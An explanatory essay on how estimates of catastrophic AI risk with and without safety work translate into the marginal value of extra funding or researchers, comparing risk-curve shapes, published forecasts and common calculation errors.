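# From Baseline Risk Estimates to the Marginal Value of AI Safety Work

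## What do baseline risk, with-effort risk and marginal value mean?

Estimates of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence usually give a single probability, informally called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that people typically use the term to mean the chance of human extinction within this century, although usage varies a lot. AI safety work is deliberate effort to lower p(doom). It includes technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, testing of new models, and policy work on the rules that AI companies must follow.

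Charitable funders and career advisors rely on these probabilities, but the value of extra work depends on the difference between the risk without that work and the risk with it. A 10% chance of catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself show that another million dollars or another researcher would be worth a great deal, though either may well be.

### The risk curve

The risk curve, R(x), gives the probability of catastrophe if the world does a total amount x of safety work, measured in dollars or in years of researchers' time. If we could rerun the next hundred years many thousands of times, with the same technology and politics, and change only the amount of safety work, R(x) would be the share of runs with x work that ended in catastrophe. Nobody can run this experiment, so any actual risk curve is somebody's judgement. Treating all safety work as one quantity is also crude, since a million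 dollars can buy excellent research or useless research, so it helps to think of x as work of typical quality.

The no-effort risk, R(0), is the probability of catastrophe if nobody did any deliberate safety work. In reality, people already do such work and will do more. If w is the total amount of work that will happen regardless of what one particular donor or job-seeker decides, then R(w) is the expected-path risk. If the donor or job-seeker adds one unit of work, the risk becomes R(w + 1). "Baseline risk" can mean either R(0) or R(w), so it helps to specify which one is meant.

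Suppose the risk is 12% with no effort and no amount of work can push it below 4%. If each unit of work halves the risk above 4%, then the risk after x units is R(x) = 4% + 8% × 2^(−x).

| Total safety work, x | Risk, R(x) | Removed by the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 4 percentage points |
| 1 | 8% | 2 points |
| 2 | 6% | 1 point |
| 3 | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 4.008% | 0.004 points |

Suppose the world will do two units of work anyway. The no-effort risk is 12%, the expected-path risk is 6%, and the risk after one further unit is 5%. The first two units remove 6 percentage points, an average of 3 points per unit, but the marginal effect of the next unit is 1 point. A funder who credited the next unit with the average effect would overrate it threefold. If early work mostly lays the groundwork for later work, though, risk falls slowly at first and then faster, so the average may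 underrate the next unit.

Most real decisions concern much less than a unit, since one researcher is a small fraction of the field. The effect of such a small addition depends on the slope of the curve at w, written R′(w). Adding Δx lowers the risk by about −R′(w) × Δx. On the made-up curve, the slope at two units is about −1.4 points per unit, so adding a hundredth of a unit removes about 0.014 points. Adding a whole unit removes 1 point rather than 1.4 because the curve flattens. The marginal value of the work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of avoiding a catastrophe, which gives the work's benefit on top of what will happen anyway.

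The level of risk on this curve is a poor guide to how much further work would reduce it. The risk after ten units of work is only a third lower than after two, but the next unit removes about 1/256 as much risk. A 4% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, but on this curve further work would barely reduce it.

A second easy mistake is to confuse relative and absolute reductions in risk. A fall from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the risk, which is one percentage point, or 100 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). A fall from 1% to 0.9% also removes a tenth of the risk, but only 10 basis points. So someone who believes that a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk has to say what the risk is before anyone can work out the absolute reduction, which is 100 basis points starting from 10% but fewer than 4 starting from 0.38%. The right level to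 use is the expected-path risk, because the programme can only remove a share of the risk left once everyone else has done their part.

Nobody knows w, so a forecaster who gives a plain probability of catastrophe has averaged, at least implicitly, over the amounts of safety work that might happen. Suppose one unit and three units are equally likely. The average amount is two units, but the average risk on the made-up curve is 6.5%, halfway between 8% and 5%. This is slightly higher than the 6% risk at exactly two units, because doing one unit less raises the risk by two percentage points, while doing one unit more lowers it by only one.

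### How much effort lies behind the published figures

Few people who publish a risk estimate say how much safety work it assumes. Jones (2025) is an exception. The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* sets the risk of extinction "with zero mitigation effort" at 1% over the next decade or so, which is R(0) by definition. At the level of spending Jones calculates to be optimal, the remaining risk is 0.67%, so the model contains two different figures that could be called "the risk".

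The evidence for the 1% doesn't clearly match the definition. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, but doesn't mention that they were told to imagine a world without mitigation. If they answered about the world they actually expect, they gave an expected-path risk, and their estimate of the no-effort risk should be even higher, provided they think safety work helps. Jones does call the 1% conservative.

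In 2022, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a profile of AI risk, written mainly by Benjamin Hilton, that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Hilton called the figure an "overall guess", based it on other people's estimates, and attached no condition about effort. It is most naturally read as an all-things-considered probability, which makes it an expected-path risk, but it also depends on whatever the people behind those estimates assumed. Hilton also estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem, but didn't indicate whether the 10% assumes that number stays at 300 or grows to 30,000.

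Forecasting tournaments come closer to a clean estimate of expected-path risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with strong records on other prediction questions) and experts in the relevant fields for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an overview of such estimates, lists 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. The question specifies an outcome and a date but not the amount of safety work, so forecasters who want to be right have to account for whatever people will do about the danger.

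This makes the low figure hard to interpret. One superforecaster might answer 0.38% because they think AI is harmless whatever anyone does, while another might give the same answer because they think AI is very dangerous but expect governments and companies to react in time. They would expect very different outcomes if the reaction fell short. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. According to Globaia, the median among AI researchers doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether respondents now see more danger at every level of effort or expect less effort.

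In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes together, at one in six. The book's estimates already allow for a substantial response to the risks, and Ord writes that assuming business as usual would have made them "substantially higher". In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the business-as-usual figure at about one in three. Ord compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thinks humanity will probably take one out before pulling the trigger and could more or less take out both if it really tried.

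Ord's one in three is the risk under business as usual, which Ord agreed, when Koehler asked, means carrying on with roughly the present efforts rather than doing nothing at all. If those efforts help, Ord's R(0) must be higher than one in three, but Ord doesn't say how much higher. Ord also concedes that business as usual is hard to define, since it could mean effort that stays at one level or effort that continues along its present trend. Ord prefers the one in six partly because it is an ordinary probability, which is simply a best guess about what will happen.

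The one in three also includes risks other than AI. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance of losing control of the future if they do. He gives no matching AI figure for business as usual. Doubling the one in ten to one in five would be a guess, though one with some basis, since Ord singles out AI and engineered pandemics when explaining why people will respond.

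The gap between Ord's two risk totals, which assume different amounts of safety work, is one in six, or about 17 percentage points. Ord already expects the response that accounts for this gap, so someone deciding whether to contribute on top of it can only work on the one-in-six risk that remains. Ord suggests at one point that one in three might make the better headline figure, because it is roughly the risk humanity could eliminate if it got its act together. That would be a fair measure of how much depends on humanity's response as a whole, but not of how much the next contributor can change.

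These figures differ in how they define disaster as well as in how much effort they assume. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which is a very demanding standard. Ord also counts a permanent loss of control over the future, even if people survive it, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten finds that Ord's total for all causes is 16 times the superforecasters' and 2.5 times the experts'. That comparison treats everything in Ord's total as extinction, so some of the gap comes from his broader definition of disaster.

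Another possible reference point is a safety field that stops growing. In the 2023 post *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky sees a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding an AI takeover even with "essentially no growth from here". If the field will in fact grow and its work helps, the risk with effort frozen at its current level lies between R(0) and R(w).

Some people give separate probabilities for separate futures, which is more informative than a single overall probability because readers can't recover the separate estimates from an average. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the United States and China strike a verified deal to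 slow down. His team gives such a deal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If we treat "more likely than not" as just 50% and ignore the difference between loss of control and total catastrophe, the weighted average is between 43% and 48%.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) goes further and comes fairly close to sketching a whole risk curve. It describes five worlds with progressively less political will for safety. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for careful work, and Greenblatt put its risk of AI takeover at 7%. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort and a 75% risk. Of the estimates here above Jones's 1%, it is the closest to a no-effort risk. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each AI company trying to implement safety measures. Its risk is about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck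 is political will not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA. The essay also reports that Greenblatt has since raised Plan A's risk to about 19%, which narrows the gap between Plans D and A from 38 points to 26.

Even a set of estimates like this is hard to turn into a slope. The plans differ not only in how much safety work gets done, but also in how fast companies build AI and how much time they have, so moving from one plan to the next partly means moving to a different curve. Greenblatt also ranks the plans by political will and doesn't estimate how many dollars or researchers it would take to get from one to another. Even if Plan A is 26 points safer than Plan D, we don't know how far one more grant would move the world towards Plan A.

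## How is the gap between two risk estimates turned into the value of one more unit of work?

If somebody did attach an amount of money to each of two risk estimates, a donor could start to work out what a further grant would achieve. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the world does no safety work and 15% if it spends $10 billion, as everyone expects it to. So R(0) = 20%, w = $10 billion and R(w) = 15%. The gap is 5 percentage points, or 500 basis points, so the average cost of reducing risk is $20 million per basis point.

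This division requires both estimates to cover the same kind of catastrophe over the same period, in worlds that differ only in how much safety work people do. The gap is also less certain than either estimate. If each estimate could be a point too high or too low, the true gap could be from 3 to 7 points, and the average cost per point could be from $14 million to $33 million.

To get from the average to the marginal effect, the donor needs the slope of the risk curve at $10 billion. Two points can't settle it, since any number of curves pass through both of them, so the donor has to pick a curve, and should have some reason for the pick. The slope then gives the price of the next basis point:

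price of the next basis point = 0.0001 / (−R′(w))

A slope of half a percentage point per billion dollars, for example, is 50 basis points per billion, or $20 million for each.

The last step is to multiply the reduction in risk by V, the value of avoiding the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, one basis point is worth 800,000 lives in expectation, and $20 million per basis point comes to $25 a life. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, values each life at $5,000, roughly what the evaluator GiveWell's top charities spend to save one. That makes a basis point worth $4 billion. Jones instead uses the $10 million or so that American policymakers put on a life, which implies that each person should be willing to pay $1,000 to avoid one basis point of mortality risk. The two values per life differ by a factor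 of 2,000, and neither counts future generations. V matters a great deal when a donor compares AI safety with, say, malaria nets, but it cancels out when the donor compares two ways of reducing the same risk, so that comparison depends only on the slope.

### Seven curves through the same two points

Every curve in the table starts at a risk of 20% and reaches 15% at $10 billion. The total spent, x, is in billions of dollars. The last column gives tractability, defined here as the share of the remaining risk that doubling the total to $20 billion would remove.

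| Curve | Risk, R(x) | Price of the next basis point | Share of remaining risk removed by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% − 0.5% × x | $20 million | 33% |
| Log-odds falling in a straight line | ln(R/(1 − R)) = −1.386 − 0.0348x | $22.5 million | 26% |
| Exponential decline, floor of 5% | 5% + 15% × (2/3)^(x/10) | $25 million | 22% |
| Square root | 20% − 5% × √(x/10) | $40 million | 14% |
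| Exponential decline, floor of 14% | 14% + 6% × (1/6)^(x/10) | $56 million | 5.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20% − 2.5% × log₁₀(x/0.1), once x exceeds 0.1 | $92 million | 5.0% |
| Constant fraction per doubling | 20% × (1 + x/0.1)^(−0.0623) | $108 million | 4.2% |

The dearest basis point costs more than five times as much as the cheapest, although all seven curves agree completely about both risk estimates.

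A straight line suits repetitive work. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of clearing a huge pile of trash from a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Safety testing would fit this pattern if every test cost the same and removed the same amount of risk. The pattern can't last, because this line reaches zero risk at $40 billion.

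The log-odds curve avoids that problem by using the odds of catastrophe, R/(1 − R), instead of the probability. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, and a 15% risk means 3 to 17. Each additional billion dollars cuts the odds by the same 3.4%, so the risk keeps falling but never reaches zero. Equal effort moves a 50% risk by more percentage points than it moves a 2% risk or a 98% risk. That seems sensible if a world that is almost certainly safe, or almost certainly doomed, is hard to change.

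If researchers find dangerous flaws at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered, we might expect risk to fall exponentially towards a floor, as on the previous section's made-up curve. The floor is the risk that safety work can't remove. Lizka Vaintrob doubts in *ITN 201* (2025) that any amount of investment in technical alignment research (which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend) could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero.

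The next basis point of risk reduction costs more than twice as much with a floor of 14% as with a floor of 5%. With a 5% floor, the $10 billion removes a third of the risk that money can remove. With a 14% floor, it removes five-sixths, and further spending could lower the risk by at most another 100 basis points. A donor who knows only that the risk falls from 20% to 15% can't tell which floor applies.

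### Problems of unknown difficulty

The logarithmic curve comes from an argument about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of essays in 2014 on how to value work on such problems, and *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* is the overview. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

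In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, a problem has a threshold D. Once people have spent D the problem is completely solved, and before that they have nothing to show for their money. Nobody knows D in advance. As a rough test of real ignorance, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. Someone that unsure should spread their probability fairly smoothly over many orders of magnitude. Through the middle of the range it is then not far wrong to treat every tenfold step as equally likely, so that D is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If the lowest plausible difficulty is a and the highest is b, the chance that a total of z solves the problem is

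ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

and the chance that the next dollar solves it is 1 / (z × ln(b/a)). Every doubling of the total adds the same chance of success, while the value of one more dollar falls in proportion to the total.

Suppose AI safety comes down to one central problem, that solving it would cost between $100 million and $1 trillion, and that a solution would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The range spans four tenfold increases, each equally likely to contain the true cost. Spending $10 billion covers the first two, so it has an even chance of solving the problem and the expected risk is 15%, as in the example. The next dollar has about one chance in 92 billion of being the one that solves it. A solution removes 1,000 basis points of risk, so at this level of spending each basis point costs about $92 million.

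This price applies before anyone knows whether the $10 billion will solve the problem. In half of the possible futures it does, and extra money adds nothing. If the world has spent the $10 billion and the problem is clearly still unsolved, those futures are no longer possible, the range of possible difficulties shrinks to two tenfold steps, and the price halves to about $46 million. In this model, failure so far makes the next dollar more valuable because it shows that the dollar is still needed. Failure also shows that the problem isn't easy, but the model already accounts for that by ruling out every difficulty below $10 billion.

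Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) explains why valuing extra work from a single best guess of a problem's difficulty can go badly wrong. Suppose the best guess is that a solution takes $10.05 billion, and the world will otherwise spend $10 billion. Another $50 million then seems to guarantee a solution. But if the difficulty could be anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, the same $50 million raises the chance of a solution by only about half a basis point, and the best guess has overstated its value more than a thousandfold. Moorhouse doubts that people make the mistake this explicitly, but worries that some overestimate the chance that they or their community will make the decisive difference on AI.

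The range is a guess, but a bad guess has a limited effect on the estimate because the range enters through a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with fusion. Suppose fusion research costs $5 billion a year, a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there's a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth roughly 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or $22. If reaching that 50% chance took a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the value would only fall to $11. The value can fall much further if the problem is probably impossible, or so obviously far from solved that success near the current level of total spending can be ruled out.

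The fusion calculation also measures a different benefit. An extra dollar spent on fusion mostly brings a solution forward, so society enjoys it for slightly longer. AI safety work has to raise the chance that a solution arrives before the catastrophe.

### Fields with many problems

AI safety may well be a collection of smaller problems rather than one big one. Returns can be logarithmic in that case too, and not just as an expression of ignorance. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with roughly as many problems at each order, and where harder problems are on average no more useful to solve than easy ones. If people start with the easiest, solving all the problems that cost about $10 million each yields about as much benefit as solving all those that cost about $1 million each, but costs ten times as much in total. So each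 tenfold increase in spending buys about the same progress. The argument doesn't apply to fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others, because the single-problem model fits those better.

People don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a spreadsheet model in which they work on everything at once. It had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort should be a fifth of the return after 200 units. In the model it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 expected under logarithmic returns, because few problems were left and effort became concentrated on them. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspects the discrepancy is mostly an artefact, since research usually opens up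 new questions rather than running out of them.

Some historical evidence also suggests that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily while the resources going into science grew exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, so resources that double at regular intervals produce steady progress. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar pattern, although it's unclear how much of this is because researchers had already found the easy drugs.

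Cotton-Barratt also mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. Under a square-root model, the next basis point in the example would cost $40 million, less than half the logarithmic price. AI safety is arguably new enough for this to be the better model, but the number of leading contributors is a weak proxy for progress, let alone for a reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

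The last curve in the table adds one more assumption, that separate advances multiply. If either of two safeguards would halve the risk on its own, both together leave a quarter of it. Cotton-Barratt uses the same idea to explain why manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Improvements in efficiency accumulate logarithmically as production grows, and each one cuts the remaining cost by some fraction. Put risk in place of cost and the result is

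R(x) = R(0) × (1 + x/x₀)^(−k)

With x₀ at $100 million, k must be about 0.062 for the curve to reach 15% at $10 billion. Each doubling of the total then removes about 4.2% of the remaining risk. If both safeguards would fail for the same reason, though, the second adds little protection and the multiplication understates the risk.

The formula includes x₀, roughly the amount of money the field needs before doublings start to count, because doubling zero gives zero. The choice of x₀ is close to arbitrary, but it affects the answer considerably. The next basis point costs $160 million if x₀ is $10 million, and $61 million if x₀ is $1 billion. This is because a smaller x₀ fits more doublings into the same $10 billion, so each doubling must have achieved less.

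Returns to safety work may not be logarithmic. The usual explanation for logarithmic returns is that people take the easiest gains first, but *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that this largely assumes its conclusion. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* accepts something like a logarithm on average but thinks the true curve is extraordinarily hard to determine and could easily have odd bends. Without specific knowledge of how safety work reduces risk, a logarithmic curve is still a better default than a straight line, because a straight line assumes that the field's thousandth project is as good as its first.

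### When returns increase

Sometimes the next dollar achieves more than the last one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats diminishing returns as the norm for whole problem areas and increasing returns as more likely inside single organisations. But a field can also have a known minimum cost, below which hardly anything works.

A commenter on Kwa's post uses COVID vaccines to show that doubling the funding for a problem can achieve little if the total is still too small. Going from $1 million to $2 million gave no appreciable chance of success, because $2 million could never pay to distribute vaccines to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given one. Another commenter looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but gave up after finding no organisation working on it that could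 take the money. Parts of AI safety could have similar thresholds. For example, a treaty that needs two governments does little if only one joins, and a test that only makes sense on the largest models needs enough funding to run it on them.

Suppose, in the running example, that the first $8 billion doesn't reduce the risk at all, and the risk then falls in a straight line to 15% at $10 billion. The next basis point costs only $4 million, a fifth of the average, because the $8 billion of groundwork is already paid for. This rate can't last long either, since the risk would reach zero at $16 billion.

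Below such a threshold, the conversion misleads in the opposite direction. Someone who compared the risk at zero spending with the risk at $5 billion would find no gap and might conclude that safety work is useless, when a little more spending would start to reduce the risk. A small donor's grant is worth little unless others give enough for the total to cross the threshold.

Increasing returns of this kind depend on knowing roughly where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion, this is Cotton-Barratt's problem of unknown difficulty again. The problem is still solved all at once, but the expected risk declines smoothly as spending rises, because each dollar has some chance of being the one that reaches the threshold. So believing that safety work is all-or-nothing doesn't by itself justify a low price per basis point. One also has to believe that the threshold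 is close to what the world will spend anyway, and have good grounds for such a precise estimate.

### Where the next unit falls between the two points

The straight line gives the lowest price in the table because it is the only one of the seven curves that doesn't flatten out before $10 billion. That ranking assumes the donor is giving near the $10 billion end of the curves. If the world is still near the start, the ranking changes.

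*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows this with people instead of dollars. The post assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no workforce, that the field currently has 350 people, and that returns are logarithmic. One more career then lowers the risk by 49 microdooms (millionths), or about half a basis point. If returns were linear, each of the 100,000 people would avert only 2 microdooms. Assuming logarithmic rather than linear returns therefore makes the next person about 25 times as valuable here, whereas in the running example it makes the next basis point almost five times as expensive.

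The reason is that a logarithmic curve is steepest at the start, which implies that the first 350 people already account for about half of the 20-point reduction. The curve is still steep when the next person joins, but the remaining 99,650 people would average only about one microdoom each. Anyone who doubts that 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 points should also doubt the estimate of 49 microdooms for the next person, since both come from the same curve.

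The post also tries a straight line in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which gives 10 microdooms per career. It presents these as separate models, and their results differ because the assumed gap and workforce change along with the curve. A fair comparison of curves has to hold the gap and the workforce fixed, as the table does.

### The mismatch error

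Many estimates start from tractability instead of two risk estimates. Someone judges that doubling the effort would remove, say, 4.2% of the problem, and multiplies this percentage by the size of the problem. This works only if the percentage and the size refer to the same problem.

In the running example, a doubling from $10 billion to $20 billion removes 4.2% of the remaining 15% risk, or 63 basis points. If the donor instead multiplies the 4.2% by the no-effort risk of 20%, the result is 84 basis points, a third too high. This error makes the price of the next basis point look like $81 million when it is $108 million.

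In general, the mistake inflates the benefit by a factor of R(0)/R(w), which grows as the expected work removes more risk. Using Greenblatt's 75% for almost no effort instead of his 45% for roughly today's world would overstate the benefit of further work by two-thirds. It is also possible to understate the benefit. If someone judges that a doubling would remove a certain share of the original 20% risk but multiplies that share by 15%, their answer will be a quarter too low.

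The 80,000 Hours method multiplies the good done by solving a problem (scale), the fraction of it that a given proportional increase in effort would solve (solvability), and how large a proportional increase one more dollar or person represents (neglectedness). 80,000 Hours defines solvability as the fraction of the "remaining problem" that a doubling of direct effort would solve, but its table for scoring solvability refers to the problem "defined in Scale". The two agree if scale means the value of eliminating the remaining risk, but not if a reader takes scale from an estimate of the risk in a world without safety work.

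The problem can be defined as either the no-effort risk or only the risk that remains, as long as the whole calculation uses the same definition. A commenter on Kwa's post explains that if we redefine a problem to include only its unsolved part, each percent of it is worth less, but a dollar solves a larger percentage of it, so the two changes cancel. In the example, 63 basis points is 4.2% of the remaining risk and about 3.1% of the no-effort risk. Multiplying each percentage by the corresponding total risk gives 63 basis points in both cases.

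Vaintrob describes a related mistake, in which people define a problem broadly when judging its importance but narrowly when counting the work already going into it. Suppose a donor counts only the $10 billion spent on work labeled AI safety, while companies spend another $10 billion on ordinary reliability and security work that reduces the same risk just as well. An extra $100 million then adds 0.5% to the relevant total rather than 1%, so with the same tractability per doubling it removes about half as much risk.

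"Doubling" can also be ambiguous. The curve in the example depends on the total the world will ever spend, but 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending. If the $10 billion is spread evenly over ten years, doubling one year's budget raises the total by a tenth. That removes about 9 basis points of risk, while doubling the total removes 63. A donor who confuses the two therefore overstates the benefit about sevenfold, a much bigger error than using the wrong baseline risk.

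## Why does a high no-effort risk say nothing by itself about tractability?

Converting a risk estimate into the marginal value of safety work depends on the slope of the risk curve, or how quickly risk falls as effort increases. The no-effort risk is only the height of the curve at its starting point, and from there the curve can fall steeply, gently or hardly at all. A high no-effort risk therefore doesn't imply that there are many ways to reduce the danger, and it can't substitute for direct evidence about the slope, which is scarce.

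Suppose one world has a no-effort risk of 90%, which unlimited effort would reduce to 89%. Another has a no-effort risk of 5%, which unlimited effort would reduce to 1%. Without effort, the first world is 18 times as dangerous, but effort can remove four times as much risk in the second. The removable share, the fraction of the no-effort risk that unlimited effort could eliminate, is about 1% in the first world and 80% in the second.

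What the next dollar achieves depends on the cost of removing risk as well as on how much can be removed. Suppose it costs $100 million to remove the one percentage point in the dangerous world and $40 billion to remove the four points in the safer one. If risk falls in proportion to spending, removing a basis point costs $1 million in the dangerous world and $100 million in the safer one. A small donor would then do more good in the world that is almost certainly doomed, at least until someone has spent the $100 million.

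The level of risk does limit what safety work can achieve, since all of it together can't remove more than R(0), and further work can't remove more than R(w). If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, no project can lower the risk by more than 0.38 percentage points. A low enough estimate can therefore rule out an expensive programme, but a high one doesn't show that the programme would work. Further work could even raise the risk, since work that makes AI safer might also make it more useful and speed up its development.

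### The chance of making a difference

In a Pascal's mugging, someone asks you to give up something valuable for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and accepting seems to maximize expected value. Critics sometimes describe AI safety work this way, and defenders sometimes reply that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because catastrophe isn't improbable. Thornley (2026) rejects that reply in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, using a thought experiment. God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to guarantee heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell is no reason to think the stranger can change the outcome.

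In the comments on Thornley's post, one reader defends the original answer. The reader thinks people who give it are usually discussing what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley readily grants that a high risk comes with a good chance of averting it when the actor is the United States government or the whole world. But he considers the premise far too doubtful to leave unstated when the actor is one person deciding on a career.

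Another commenter argues that an action's tiny chance of success is no objection to it if a great many such actions would together make a large difference, since refusing each of them would leave everybody in hell. This is a good reply to someone who distrusts small probabilities in themselves, but it assumes that the actions do add up, which depends on how much more effort would lower the risk. Thornley is fairly optimistic that it would lower the risk, because most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. His argument is rough, but it does address how much effort can change the risk, and it would be just as good if the risk were 5% instead of 50%.

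### Multiplying by a fixed fraction

The inference from a high risk to a high value usually enters through a multiplication. An analyst assumes that some piece of work removes a fraction f of the risk and calculates

benefit = f × R(w) × V

where V is again the value of avoiding the catastrophe. With f and V held fixed, twice the risk means twice the benefit. The analyst hasn't discovered that work is worth more when the risk is high, because the formula assumes it. If a programme removed 1% of the no-effort risk in both of the worlds above, it would take 0.9 percentage points off the 90% and only 0.05 points off the 5%. It would look 18 times as valuable in the world where all possible effort can remove just one point.

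The assumption is also common outside AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's widely cited estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes assumes a 1% relative reduction in the risk. According to a summary of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, the estimate also leaves out the risk of extinction from every other cause. Once those risks are included, removing 1% of the biological risk removes much less than 1% of the total.

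*Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Justis, an editor of AI safety research, gives a clear example of this multiplication for AI. Justis starts with a 6% chance that AI destroys the world, close to the estimates of the philosopher Will MacAskill (3%) and the researcher Katja Grace (7%). If some interventions would cut this risk by a tenth, and we have a 10% chance of identifying them and then a 10% chance of carrying them out, trying saves 480,000 of the world's 8 billion lives in expectation. Justis estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, saves a life for about $4,000. On those numbers, the AI plan saves more lives per dollar if it costs less than $1.92 billion.

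Justis accepts the 6% but gives to the malaria charity anyway, because both 10% chances seem far too high. Engineering ideas rarely work the first time, and hardly anyone has slowed a technology down against strong economic pressure. The major governments and technology companies would also have to accept any solution. If each of the two chances is 1%, the same plan saves 4,800 lives and is worth no more than $19.2 million. Justis still thinks the world should spend more on AI safety, and admits that counting future generations could change the answer a great deal.

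One commenter finds it odd that Justis is 94% sure things will be fine by default and also extremely sure that nobody can fix them if they aren't. Few problems are either fine by default or nearly impossible to fix, and the commenter asks why AI couldn't pose a danger that 1,000 researchers could remove in ten years. The commenter also distrusts long chains of reasonable-sounding probabilities, since people can get almost any answer by dividing up a claim differently. Justis replied by raising the assumed cut in risk from 1% to 10%, and said that overall odds of one in a thousand felt about as plausible as one in ten thousand. This change raised the estimated value of the work tenfold, while the estimated risk stayed at 6%.

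Even if the fraction really is fixed, value needn't rise with risk, because V can depend on the risk too. In the simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Getting through the present century is then worth v/r, since a lower risk means more centuries to come. Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction f produces a benefit of

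f × r × v/r = f × v

and the level of risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is worth a tenth as much. Under other assumptions, as Harris explains in a summary of the paper, the case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

The effect is larger if the reduction is permanent. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) considers permanently halving a yearly extinction risk. Going from 50% to 25% adds two years to humanity's life expectancy, while going from 1% to 0.5% adds a hundred.

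All these results depend on the danger recurring every century or every year. Many people who worry about AI think of it as a one-time danger, after which the risk would be much lower. In that case, a high risk from AI doesn't make the future after it less valuable. The objection also doesn't apply to a donor who counts only the lives of people alive today.

### Why the estimate is high

We can divide the possible futures into three groups: those that are safe even if nobody does any safety work, those that are lost whatever anyone does, and those where the outcome depends on effort. The no-effort risk is the combined probability of the second and third groups. It doesn't show how large each one is, and only the third gives anyone a reason to act.

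Two forecasters can therefore agree on a no-effort risk of 50% but disagree about how much of it safety work could remove. The first thinks that no method could control an AI much more capable than people, and that competition makes it impossible to stop companies from building one. This forecaster puts 45% on lost futures and 5% on undecided ones, so the removable share of the risk is 10%. The second thinks that fairly ordinary precautions would work if someone paid for them. This forecaster puts 5% on lost futures and 45% on undecided ones, so the removable share is 90%.

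A risk that is high because the problem is hard suggests low tractability, but one that is high because nobody has tried to reduce it may suggest high tractability. We can't tell these cases apart from the no-effort risk, since it assumes that nobody tries. Neglect isn't clear evidence of easy gains either, because people may have looked at the problem and avoided it when they saw no way to make progress.

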